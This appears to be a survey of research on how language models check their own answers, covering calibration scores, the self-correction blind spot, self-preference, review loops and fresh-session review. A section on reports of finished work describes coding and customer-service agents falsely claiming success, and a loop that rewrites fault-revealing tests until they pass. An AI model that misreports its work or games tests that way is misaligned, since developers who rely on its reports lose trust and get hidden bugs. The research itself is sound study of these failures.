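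A developer can turn a model's evaluation of its answer into a score without access to its internal states. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed a model a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and read off the probability of "true". They called this P(True). If the model gives the next token a probability p_T of being a form of "True" and p_F of being a form of "False", a common version of the score is

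P(True) = p_T / (p_T + p_F)

With p_T = 0.6 and p_F = 0.2, for example, the score is 0.75.

Kadavath and colleagues tested models with up to 52 billion parameters. Answers that a model scored above 0.5 were much more likely to be correct than its answers in general. Showing a model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them improved its judgment, especially for short answers. Models of every size judged answers from smaller models better than they judged their own. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to the boundary of what it considers valid, though it may also be overconfident about them.

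Getting the score requires an extra run of the model, so it needs to be more informative than the probabilities the model has already computed. Phalod (2026) tested this in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* with five small models and two sets of multiple-choice questions. ARC-Challenge contains difficult questions that require reasoning and knowledge, while TruthfulQA targets common misconceptions. Each model chose the option with the highest average log-probability per token and then judged its choice. The table shows the AUROC of each score, which measures how well it separated right choices from wrong ones.

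| Model | ARC: average log-probability | ARC: P(True) | ARC: summed log-probability | TruthfulQA: average | TruthfulQA: P(True) | TruthfulQA: summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Phi-2 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
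| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.58 |

On ARC-Challenge, P(True) was clearly the best score for three of the five models. If Qwen2.5-7B answered only when it was confident enough to keep its error rate at 10%, it could answer 46% of the questions using P(True), 33% using summed log-probability and 1% using the average. On TruthfulQA, summed log-probability did better than P(True) for every model. TinyLlama's score of 0.36 is worse than chance, so it tended to be more confident in its wrong choices than in its right ones. Phrasing the check as an audit raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on TruthfulQA from 0.55 to 0.62.

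The comparison with summed log-probability isn't exact, because Phalod scored that method on its own choice of answers. The average may also be a poor way to choose an option, in which case some of the errors that P(True) detected on ARC-Challenge came from the scoring method rather than gaps in the model's knowledge.

Phalod suggests that a model may recognize uncertainty in fragile reasoning yet fail to notice that a fluent answer is false. The trivia results also suggest this. The model judges the finished text against the question, using the same knowledge that produced the text. It can catch a planned error when it has enough knowledge to recognize a wrong answer but failed to retrieve the right one. If it has learned a misconception, the wrong answer will seem to fit the question both when it writes the answer and when it checks it. Phalod's results support this explanation but don't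 establish it, because the two sets of questions also differ in other ways.

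## Why a model corrects an error in another's text and misses it in its own

Many models correct a mistake in a user's message but leave the identical mistake alone in their own turn. Gemma's check of its trivia answers depended on the question, the answer and what the model knew, but these factors alone can't explain this, because they are the same wherever the mistake appears. Different researchers have attributed the difference to the label on the message, the fact that the model wrote the text, or the familiarity of the wording.

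### The same mistake in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, measured the gap by planting mistakes. In one version of a test item, the user asks what 1 + 1 is, and Tsui starts the model's reply with "The answer is 3." In the other, the user's message contains both the question and that sentence, and the model replies to it. Tsui recorded whether the model still arrived at the right answer. The *self-correction blind spot* is the share of errors that a model corrects in a user's message but not in its own turn:

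blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

If a model recovers from 80% of the errors in user messages and from 28% of the same errors in its own turn, its blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80 = 0.65.

Tsui tested 14 open models that answer without a long chain of thought on three sets of problems, using greedy decoding. The blind spot averaged 64.5%. The table shows average accuracy and a blind spot calculated from those averages.

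| Problems | Planted errors | Error in user's message | Error in model's turn | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 286 trivial questions | Off by one, or the wrong one of two numbers | 91% | 50% | 0.45 |
| 1,313 school mathematics problems | Reasoning errors written by GPT-4.1 | 88% | 18% | 0.79 |
| 448 harder mathematics problems | Real errors from language models | 62% | 20% | 0.68 |

On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of the errors in its own turn and Qwen3-14B from 0.4%. Two closed models also had a blind spot, Claude 3.5 Haiku at 52.5% and Claude Sonnet 4 at 41.4%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. All of these models are well behind the current frontier.

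Because the blind spot is a ratio, it can be large when the difference in accuracy is small. On the harder mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 18% of errors in user messages and 2% in its own turn, which gives a blind spot of 0.89 but a difference of 16 points. Claude Sonnet 4 had a smaller blind spot on the trivial questions, 0.57, but its accuracy was 57 points lower on its own errors, falling from nearly 100% in user messages to 43% in its own turn.

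### Mistakes the models made themselves

Tsui also collected mistakes that three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had made on their own, then showed each model its own mistakes in a user message. The models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the dataset. The samples were small, and the lowest rates are barely distinguishable from zero.

Tsui treats these figures as a lower bound on how many of its own errors a model had the knowledge to catch. They are less useful for measuring the effect of moving the text out of the model's own turn. They cover only mistakes the model hadn't corrected, so its accuracy in its own turn is zero by definition, and almost any second attempt would get a few right. A fairer comparison would also give the model a second attempt in its own turn.

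Most of a model's everyday errors reflect its beliefs, which stay the same when the error is moved to another message. The 64.5% figure therefore doesn't mean that a model would fix two thirds of its everyday errors if someone else presented them.

### Does the model read what it meant to write?

Human writers are usually said to miss their own errors because they see the word they intended. Tsui's results are evidence that models miss errors for a different reason. No model planned the sentence "The answer is 3." After "is", a model that can add almost certainly gives "2" a high probability, so the planted "3" is an artificial slip. If models routinely compared their text with their plan and acted on the result, they should do especially well on such errors.

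A human writer who overlooks a typo also had the right word in mind, so the models may have "seen" a 2 where the text had a 3. The multi-step problems give some evidence against this. A model that continued with the number it would have written, instead of the one in the text, would tend to reach the right final answer, and Tsui would count that as a correction. When the error was in their own turn, the models reached the right answer in only about a fifth of cases, so they mostly seem to have used the wrong number as written. The trivial questions can't test this, because nothing is left to calculate after "The answer is 3."

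This inference is weaker because Tsui didn't measure the surprisal of the planted errors. The errors in the hardest set came from real language models, and the tested models may have found some of them quite likely. Those would be closer to planned errors, which a comparison can't catch. It is much less plausible that the models found a wrong answer to 1 + 1 likely.

The two versions also give the model different tasks. It has to respond to a user's message containing an error, and correcting a false statement is a natural reply, but after an error in its own turn it only has to continue, and it can also stop. The model isn't asked to check for errors in either version, so the blind spot measures whether it interrupts itself, which may differ from how well it reviews its work when asked.

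The model's states favor "2" just before the "3" in the user's message too, so a mismatch is available in both versions. The difference in how the model responds must come from what it does with the mismatch or from something unrelated to it.

### A direction for the conversational role

Tsui looked inside Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B for what distinguishes an error in the model's own turn from the same error in a user's message. For each problem, Tsui recorded the model's state at the last token of the error in both cases and took the difference. The average difference gives a direction in the model's internal space that separates the two cases. Subtracting it while the model processes an error in its own turn moves the model's state closer to the one for an error in a user's message.

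On the school mathematics problems, this raised Llama's accuracy from 2% to 26% at a moderate strength and to 31% at a higher one. Its accuracy was 65% when the error really was in the user's message. A random direction of the same size had almost no effect, and pushing the opposite way reduced accuracy to about zero. The direction also worked on the other two sets of problems, except that Qwen's blind spot on the trivial questions was too small to show a clear effect. At the higher strength, Llama sometimes wrote the marker that opens a new assistant turn before correcting the error, as if it were replying to someone.

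This is good causal evidence that the role matters, at least in two small models, but it doesn't show that the models represent authorship. As Tsui notes, the role label and the position in the conversation always changed together, so the direction could represent either.

Tsui favors training data as the explanation for why the role matters. Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "But" and "However" in datasets used to train chat models. In five ordinary datasets the median response had none, while two datasets of reasoning traces had medians of 30 and 170. Reasoning traces are also much longer, which must account for part of the difference. Still, training data made up mostly of polished answers contains many replies that correct a user but few that correct themselves halfway through. The blind spot shrinks with further training on corrections or when "Wait" is added after the error, which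 fits this explanation.

In *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) propose a mathematical theory in which the blind spot arises exactly when disturbances to a model's states persist as it generates text. Their proof treats the user's error as a token and the model's own error as a disturbance to its states. Both errors are tokens in Tsui's design, so the proof doesn't apply to that design. Their explanation of why "Wait" works also uses a value for which their theorem implies no blind spot.

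### When someone asks for a check

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, removed one of the weaknesses in this comparison by asking for a check every time. They inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into the reasoning section of an AI agent's transcript. They kept only problems where the agent did not correct the claim in the next two turns, then told it to audit its reasoning and name any wrong result. In some conditions, they first repeated the claim word for word in a user message, a tool result or a block labeled as memory.

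Moving the claim made agents more likely to call it wrong. The change was significant in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, where the rate rose by 23 to 93 percentage points, though each combination had only 30 problems. The table shows the mathematics results for two models.

| Where the second copy stood | Qwen2.5-72B: named the error | Qwen2.5-72B: right final answer | Llama-3.3-70B: named the error | Llama-3.3-70B: right final answer |
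|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second copy | 17% | 77% | 0% | 70% |
| User message | 43% | 87% | 60% | 80% |
| Tool result | 43% | 77% | 3% | 87% |
| Memory block | 70% | 80% | 87% | 57% |

With no second copy, Llama never named the error but still gave the right answer 70% of the time. None of the differences in final accuracy is statistically significant. The models often worked the problem out again without commenting on the false claim. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models can check the claim but don't treat their own reasoning as something to name and reject.

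This also qualifies the argument from Tsui's multi-step problems, since here the models did carry on as if the error weren't there. They could have been following their original plan. But the false claim came after a correct attempt at the same problem, so they could also have read the right number in that attempt or recomputed it.

Repeating a claim draws attention to its error wherever the second copy appears, so Chen and colleagues also repeated the claim inside Qwen's own reasoning. This raised the rate at which Qwen named the error only from 17% to 23%. They attribute most of the remaining effect to the role label, but at least for Qwen and system messages, the label's meaning seems to matter more than the role itself. When they put the claim in a system message inside a meaningless tag, "xqzy", Qwen named the error in 30% of cases, no more than when they put it in plain brackets. When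 the tag was "memory", the rate was 70%.

Where an error appears can affect a model's answer as well as its comments on the error. In a separate test on problems Qwen had solved correctly, it adopted a false claim about 83% of the time when the claim appeared in its own reasoning, and at most 3.3% of the time when it came from an outside role. A single sentence telling Qwen to treat the memory as true was enough to raise the second figure to 70%.

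Text from outside doesn't always get closer scrutiny, either. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar (2026) added a note in which a supposedly verified source endorsed a wrong answer. In seven of eight models, the note overturned 45% to 88% of previously correct answers. Kumar also found that, in three families of open models, deference to a source and agreement with a user depend on partly separate internal directions. Models respond differently to different kinds of speaker, including themselves in earlier turns.

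### Familiar wording and self-preference

Before the work on roles, researchers mostly studied *self-preference*, the tendency of a model acting as judge to favor its own output over another model's. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues showed that GPT-4 could recognize its own text and linked this ability to self-preference. The same year, Wataoka and colleagues attributed self-preference to familiarity, because judges gave higher scores to text with low *perplexity* (the exponential of the average surprisal per token). A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, so it would get higher scores even if the model did not recognize it as its own.

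Later results suggest that familiarity isn't the whole explanation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared outputs with similar perplexity. Among the most familiar quarter of outputs, judges still favored their own on a programming benchmark, with a ratio of 1.48 (1 means no preference). On a health benchmark, the ratio was only 1.03. Self-preference was stronger for outputs that the judge recognized as its own.

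*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.63 between self-recognition and self-preference in the cases it classes as harmful. This correlation doesn't show that recognition causes the preference. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) reports that models tend to claim text as their own when they judge it to be better, so judging a text to be good could lead a model both to claim it and to prefer it.

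The size of the effect is also in doubt. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) applies a correction that reduces measured self-preference on a mathematics benchmark from 47% to 19% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 29% to 4% for Llama-3.3-70B. Self-preference is hard to measure by comparing different texts, because a model may prefer its own output because that output is better, or because the model makes the same mistake when judging it.

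### Rating the same work in and out of its own turn

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, write code or take actions and then rate the result. They kept the work the same and changed where it appeared. In the baseline, it appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the other conditions, it appeared in the model's previous turn, or the model rated it in the same turn in which it produced it. Models tended to rate the same work as more correct and less risky when it appeared in their own turn than in a user's message, though not every model did so in every setting.

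The clearest evidence comes from patches for real software problems, where tests could show whether a patch worked. In the baseline, the models' ratings separated working patches from failing ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the patch was in the previous turn and 0.89 when it was in the same turn. The models mostly raised their ratings of failing patches. In one setting with unsafe code, they were five times as likely to approve a patch. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer made no consistent difference.

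Khullar and colleagues then separated the effect of the role from that of authorship by having models rate one another's work. When another model's patch appeared in the rater's own turn, the bias was much weaker and often disappeared, and the AUROC stayed at 0.99. In another test, on essays the models hadn't written, seven of the ten models were harsher on average when the essay appeared in their own turn. So the assistant label alone doesn't produce the full effect. The bias was strongest for *on-policy* text, which the model had generated itself in the same context.

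Telling a model who wrote the patch had little effect. In the baseline format, ratings usually stayed within half a point on a ten-point scale whether the prompt credited the patch to the model, to another model or to nobody. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) argues that such labels matter more. Judges gave their own text an average score of 5.16 when it was labeled as theirs and 4.60 when it was labeled as someone else's. That difference is real but not much larger than the half point that Khullar and colleagues regard as small.

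A comparison with the plan would produce this pattern, but not the blind spot. When a model's own patch appears in its own turn after the original task, it matches the predictions the model forms as it reads the task. Another model's patch in the same place often won't match them. The baseline uses a new conversation, where the original plan isn't available. Most failing patches contain errors that were already in the plan, so comparing the patch with the plan wouldn't catch them.

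Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and there are others. The model may recognize its own style and then defend the work, which is closer to how Khullar and colleagues describe it. They also found the bias in reasoning models after removing the reasoning that came before the patch, which included part of the original plan. A useful test would be to rewrite a model's patch in unfamiliar wording without changing what it does. If the bias remained, familiarity and style would be less likely causes.

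### Sticking to a visible answer

People tend to think better of an option once they have chosen it, which psychologists call *choice-supportive bias*. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues tested Gemma 3 12B for this bias in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025). They asked the model which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then gave it advice from a fictitious second model and let it answer again. In half the conditions, they replaced its first answer in the transcript with "xx".

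Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. With opposing advice, the rates were 39% and 85%. When the advice was blank, Gemma never changed a visible answer, and its confidence in that answer rose even though it had no new information about the city.

The same text came before the "xx" as before the real answer, so the design happens to hold the model's plan constant. The model's greater tendency to stick with its answer must therefore have come from the written letter.

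When Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model of similar size, the effect disappeared. Gemma changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. Stated authorship had only a weak effect on code ratings, possibly because telling a model in a user's message that it wrote a text may not be enough to create a bias, even though telling it that someone else wrote the visible answer may be enough to remove one. The tasks were also very different, since Gemma chose between two letters and the code ratings required judging a whole patch.

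Kumaran and colleagues also checked whether Gemma was merely copying the visible letter. They asked it which of two numbers was even, a task it could do almost perfectly, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answers. As with Tsui's trivial questions, the error was obvious and appeared in the model's own turn. But here a new user message invited the model to reconsider, so it didn't have to interrupt itself to correct the mistake.

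## What happens when the check is part of a loop

Developers often have a model review and revise its answer repeatedly until it finds nothing wrong or reaches a limit on rounds. Each round can correct a wrong answer or spoil a right one, so a check that is informative on its own can still lower accuracy in a loop.

### The arithmetic of one round

Suppose a share a of a model's answers is right before the round. The check flags a share d of the wrong answers, and the model fixes a share r of those it flags. It also flags a share f of the right answers, and the model spoils a share b of those by changing them. If the model leaves all other answers alone, its accuracy after the round is

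a′ = a(1 − fb) + (1 − a)dr

The first term counts the right answers that survive, and the second counts the wrong answers that the model repairs.

The rates for Gemma 3 27B's trivia answers are close to a = 0.75, d = 0.32, r = 0.35 and f = 0.02. In the worst case, b = 1, the model changes every flagged right answer to a wrong one. Out of 1,000 answers, 750 are right and 250 are wrong. The check flags 80 of the wrong answers, and the model fixes 28 of them. The check also flags 15 right answers, and the model gets all of them wrong on revision. Accuracy rises from 0.75 to 0.763.

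A round improves accuracy only if it repairs more answers than it spoils:

(1 − a)dr > afb, or equivalently dr/(fb) > a/(1 − a)

In the example, the left side of the second form is 5.6 and the right side is 3. With the same rates, a model that started with more than about 85% of its answers right would get worse. The more accurate a model is, the fewer false alarms its check can raise before the round does harm. A model with 95% accuracy has 19 right answers for every wrong one, so with the same dr, the round improves accuracy only if it spoils fewer than about 0.6% of the right answers.

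### Running the same check again

If the rates stayed constant, further rounds would keep raising accuracy toward 85%. But 170 of the 237 answers still wrong after the first round have already passed the check, so the same check will probably find fewer errors among them. If d falls to 0.05 and the other rates stay the same, the second round fixes about 4 wrong answers and spoils about 15 right ones. Accuracy then drops to about 75.2%, erasing nearly all of the first round's gain.

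This result assumes that false alarms continue at the same rate, and they might not. Most of the right answers have passed the check too, and a deterministic check with an identical prompt would pass them again, so it would mainly affect the answers the model changed in the first round. If the original rates applied to those, accuracy would rise slightly, to about 0.770. A second round lowers accuracy when the verdicts on right answers are noisy, or when another request for review, especially in the same session, leads the model to reject answers it had accepted. With d at 0.05, the second round avoids lowering accuracy only if f is about 0.5% or lower.

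### GPT-4 checking its own plans

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested such a loop on GPT-4-0613, a version from 2023. They chose problems whose solutions a program can check. In the Game of 24, the model combines four numbers to make 24. In graph coloring, it assigns a limited set of colors to the points of a network so that no two connected points match. In Blocksworld, it plans moves to rearrange blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the names disguised.

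GPT-4 proposed a solution, then judged and criticized it in response to a separate prompt. If it rejected the solution, it tried again with all earlier attempts and critiques in its context, for up to 15 rounds. In other conditions, a program checked the solutions. The table shows the share of 100 problems solved in each domain, followed by GPT-4's error rates as a checker, which the researchers measured separately.

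| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Program says right or wrong | 15 independent attempts, checked by program | Wrong answers GPT-4 flags (d) | Right answers GPT-4 flags (f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 28% | 90% | 21% |
| Graph coloring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 40% | 93% | 96% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 68% | 81% | 15% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 9% | 99% | 97% |

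In graph coloring and Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 caught nearly all the wrong answers because it rejected nearly everything. It rejected 113 of 118 correct colorings, so the loop usually discarded a right answer and moved on to a worse one. In Blocksworld, GPT-4 raised far fewer false alarms, and the loop improved accuracy. Fixing about 13% of the errors it flagged there would have been enough to offset the correct answers lost in a first round.

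The formula doesn't explain the result for the Game of 24, where fixing little more than 1% of flagged errors should have been enough. The drop from 5 to 3 problems may be due to chance. GPT-4 may also have judged its successive guesses less accurately than the separate test suggests, and its critiques often contained mistakes that could have misled it.

A program that checks correctly never flags a right answer, so f is zero and accuracy can't fall. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback matters little. That fits the results on three of the four tasks, but in Blocksworld, pointing out the first error instead of just rejecting the plan raised accuracy from 60% to 87%. Independent attempts with no feedback did about as well as the loop with right-or-wrong feedback, so much of the benefit came from having several attempts and a reliable way to recognize a correct one.

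These scores are out of date, since GPT-4-0613 is several generations old. Reasoning models now run much of the loop inside a single reply, and reinforcement learning rewards them for reasoning that ends in a right answer. This can change every rate in the formula. In Tsui's tests, for instance, reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

### Rechecks that only confirm

Reasoning models often check their work, but the checks rarely change anything. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied four open models, including Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, on mathematics problems. They used GPT-5 to identify the steps in which a model rechecked a result it had already reached. About 85% to 95% of these rechecks confirmed the result.

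A high share of confirmatory rechecks doesn't show that the checks were poor. If 90% of a model's intermediate results are right, a perfect check will confirm 90% of them, while a useless check that never finds an error will confirm all of them. The labels don't separate correct confirmations from mistaken ones, because GPT-5 was told to count a recheck as confirmatory even if it reaffirmed a wrong result. The share may also depend on the problems and the labeling method. In a separate collection of about 10,000 rechecks, GPT-5 judged that roughly 30% had found or corrected an error.

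We learn more by suppressing the rechecks. Whenever one of three models began a recheck, Long and colleagues inserted a statement that the result needed no further checking. Average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points, and the reasoning became 11% to 13% shorter, so the rechecks seem to correct more answers than they spoil. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the models sometimes kept checking anyway, and the inserted statement could itself have led them to accept a wrong result.

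The researchers also tried stopping only the rechecks that resembled earlier rechecks that had found nothing. Average accuracy changed by between −0.9 and +0.6 points, and the reasoning was still 8% to 9% shorter. Many of the rechecks were apparently unnecessary, even though removing all of them did harm.

### Tests that agree with the code

When a model writes code, it can also write tests for it. A test runs the code on some input and compares the result with an expected output. The computer makes this comparison reliably, but the model supplies the expected output. If the model bases that output on what the code does instead of what it should do, the test will pass even when the code is wrong.

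Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models, including GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, write programs from task descriptions. They kept faulty programs and had the models write tests for them. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

The models detected about 14% of the faults when they wrote the tests in the same session, after the faulty code, and about 25% when they wrote the tests in a fresh session from the task description alone. The difference was statistically significant for all five models and ranged from 8 to 18 percentage points.

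The drop in detection seems to come mostly from having the faulty code in view, rather than from the original plan, which is available only in the same session. On average, detection was 11.7 points lower in the same session than with the description alone, and 13.2 points lower when the models received the description and the code together in a fresh session. Once the models could see the code, adding the task description improved detection by only 1.9 points. Asking them to reason step by step or to verify their tests did not close the gap.

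The tests the models wrote from the description alone often triggered the faulty behavior least, yet they detected the most faults. So the models that saw the code often chose inputs that triggered the fault but gave the wrong expected output. Similarly, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) found in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* that the expected outputs of four older models mostly captured what the code did. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026), five models that never saw the code wrote assertions that agreed more with the requirements than with the faulty program. That study covers only ten bugs, and the researchers derived the requirements from the differences between the faulty and the fixed code.

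The 14% and 25% figures apply to faults that are fairly hard to find, because the researchers excluded programs that failed more than half of the reference tests. The figures also don't measure how often the tests would reject correct code. Without that false alarm rate, it isn't possible to say how much a loop would gain from either kind of test.

Even without seeing the code, the models missed three quarters of the faults. This may be partly because they misread the task the same way twice, as Kimi K3 did in its engineering simulation. *Coding Triangle* (2025) found that solutions passed tests written by the same model more often than they passed the reference tests, by up to 40%. When the models supplied only random inputs and the expected outputs came from a correct solution, the difference was at most 5%. The expected outputs therefore seem to be a bigger weakness in the models' tests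 than the choice of inputs.

A loop can also remove tests that correctly detect faults. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, inserted faults into 145 past code changes from three open-source projects and had Claude Haiku 4.5 write tests for the changed code. As in common test-writing tools, the model ran each test and revised it until it passed, for up to six turns. If a test failed because it had found the fault, the model revised it as if the test were wrong.

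Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the final tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code, so they enforced the fault. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it, and those remained only because the researchers kept tests that still failed when the turns ran out, which ordinary tools would have discarded. The model hadn't written the faulty code, so the result can be explained without a plan or a preference for its own work. Charoosaei and colleagues followed the fault-enforcing tests through the projects' later changes, and 83% to 91% still accepted the fault at the end. A developer who fixed one of these faults would see a test fail and might conclude that the fix was wrong.

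### Reports on finished work

Coding agents usually end a task with a report, which a developer or another agent may rely on instead of inspecting the work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) took 435 such reports from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of developers' real conversations with coding agents, mostly Claude Code, and compared them with the records of the sessions. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim contradicted the records or went beyond what they supported.

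Yang and colleagues analyzed 339 claims that users had challenged and the agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. About 69% overstated how far the work had succeeded, while under 4% misstated which actions the agent had taken. Users may be especially likely to challenge a claim of success when they can see that something still doesn't work, so the proportions could differ among unchallenged claims.

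An agent that described its plan instead of its work would make errors like these, because it planned for the work to succeed. One agent reported adding a tooltip in seven places, but in one of them it had imported the component without displaying it. Other errors look more like careless reading. One agent filtered a tool's output so that it saw only that the tool had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, then reported that everything was clean. The tool could have found problems without fixing them. The study doesn't compare the reports with the agents' plans, so it can't show how often either explanation applies.

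In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents build and improve other agents, all nine reports that contradicted the records claimed that the work was complete. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure contradicted the records. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output in two cases, but the final file differed from every version it had run. Sol may have kept a conclusion from an earlier version after changing the code. The outdated notes in Li's experiments had a similar effect, although Sol's earlier conclusion could simply have been in its transcript.

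How often an agent wrongly claims success also depends on the setting. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed customer-service tasks by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The agents claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, but in only 3% of failed telecom tasks, where a simulated user could check the result. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the user's checks may not explain the whole gap.

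Agents seldom correct such claims on their own once a developer has noticed a problem. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identified 16,118 problems in 20,574 real coding sessions, and about 23% of them involved inaccurate reports by the agent. Agents had corrected themselves in 3% of the 1,504 problems of all kinds that were visibly resolved, and in 20% of the resolved problems that involved malformed commands and similar errors, which often produce an immediate error message. These figures understate self-correction, because the study includes only problems that a developer objected to, not those an agent fixed first.

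A second model can check a report, but it may be misled by the same confident wording. Advani had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judge whether agents had completed their customer-service tasks. None exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 at telling false claims of success from true ones, even with the full task specification. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, did better on the different task of comparing individual claims with the session records. When Yang and colleagues simply asked it to find unfaithful claims, it flagged 60% of them, along with 4% of the faithful ones. With instructions based on the kinds of errors they had found, it flagged 87% of the unfaithful claims and 2% of the faithful ones.

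## Methods that make a model check what is written

When a model reviews an answer in the conversation that produced it, its cache still contains the plan, and the answer still appears in the model's own turn. Moving the answer to a new conversation removes both conditions. Other methods keep both but add outside knowledge or make the model go over the text again. Most of these methods catch only some kinds of error, and researchers have tested several of them only on errors they inserted deliberately.

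### Fresh-session review

The procedure is to copy the finished text into a new conversation, without the discussion that led to it, and ask the model to look for errors. Song (2026) tested this in *Cross-Context Review* on 30 Korean texts by Claude Opus 4.6: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each text contained five deliberately inserted errors, 150 in total. One error made a function for counting business days treat Saturday as a working day. Opus 4.6 reviewed every text three times under each of four conditions.

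A program matched the problems that the model reported with the injected errors. Precision is the share of reported problems that matched an injected error, recall is the share of injected errors that the model found, and F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

| What the reviewer had | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New conversation, text only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
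| Original conversation, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New conversation, text and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Original conversation, second review after the first | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

(Song calculated F1 for each review before averaging, so the last column differs slightly from what the formula gives for the averages.)

The fresh session clearly outperformed only one alternative, a second review in the original conversation (p = 0.004). Its 1.5-point lead over a single same-session review could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). The first version of the paper had reported a significant advantage over all three alternatives, based on one run. Song later excluded one run of the single same-session review because 92% of the reported problems appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so it was unclear whether the model had produced them.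 With that run included, all three differences would still be significant.

Language complicates even the remaining result, because the same-session reviews were in Korean and the fresh ones in English. Using English may have helped the model reason, but the matching program compared the reports with Korean descriptions of the errors, so it may have missed some correct English reports.

The injected errors also differ from most errors a model makes itself. They were added after Opus 4.6 had written the texts, so they resemble slips, and only the same-session reviewer could have compared them with the original plan. A fresh session should have a larger advantage when the error was already in the plan. Khullar and colleagues' code ratings fit this expectation, since models were best at telling their working patches from their failing ones when the patches appeared in a new conversation.

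Song also used fresh sessions to review the paper itself. One found 15 errors, including contradictions between the abstract and the tables, but missed ten problems with the references. Seven of the 15 reference entries had invented co-authors or wrong initials. Another session found these when it focused on the references, and Song still had to correct author lists in the second version of the paper. A fresh session adds no knowledge, so a plausible name the model invented will probably still look plausible.

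### Repeating the review

Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, let Opus 4.6 ask questions about the same 30 texts and then review them again, as human reviewers often do. The model reviewed each text in a fresh session and wrote questions about it. A second session, which saw only the text and the questions, answered as the author. A third session then reviewed the text again with these answers.

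A single review found 2.64 of the five errors in an average text and raised 5.23 false alarms. With the second round included, the totals were 3.03 errors and 8.47 false alarms. The extra round therefore raised false alarms by 62%, or about eight for each additional error it found. F1 fell from 0.376 to 0.303. (Song had changed the matching method, so these scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones.)

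Part of the drop occurs because Song lowered a reviewer's precision when it reported the same error twice. Without the repeats, the averages imply a precision of about 34% for one round and 26% for two, which is a smaller but still substantial drop.

Song's explanation is that asking for new errors leads the model to produce some even after it has found the obvious ones. The model also began to criticize the author's answers instead of the text. In a pilot, telling it not to do this reduced false alarms only from 11.4 to 10.5 per text.

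Separate reviews worked better than successive ones. When Song ran three fresh reviews and kept only the findings that at least two shared, F1 was 0.393, slightly higher than for one review. Requiring agreement filters out mistakes that vary from run to run but keeps those the model makes every time.

### Asking a different model

A different model may not share those mistakes. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash review the 30 texts, each in a session without the original conversation. GPT-5.4 had an F1 of about 32%, compared with 28.6% for Opus 4.6 in a fresh session, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

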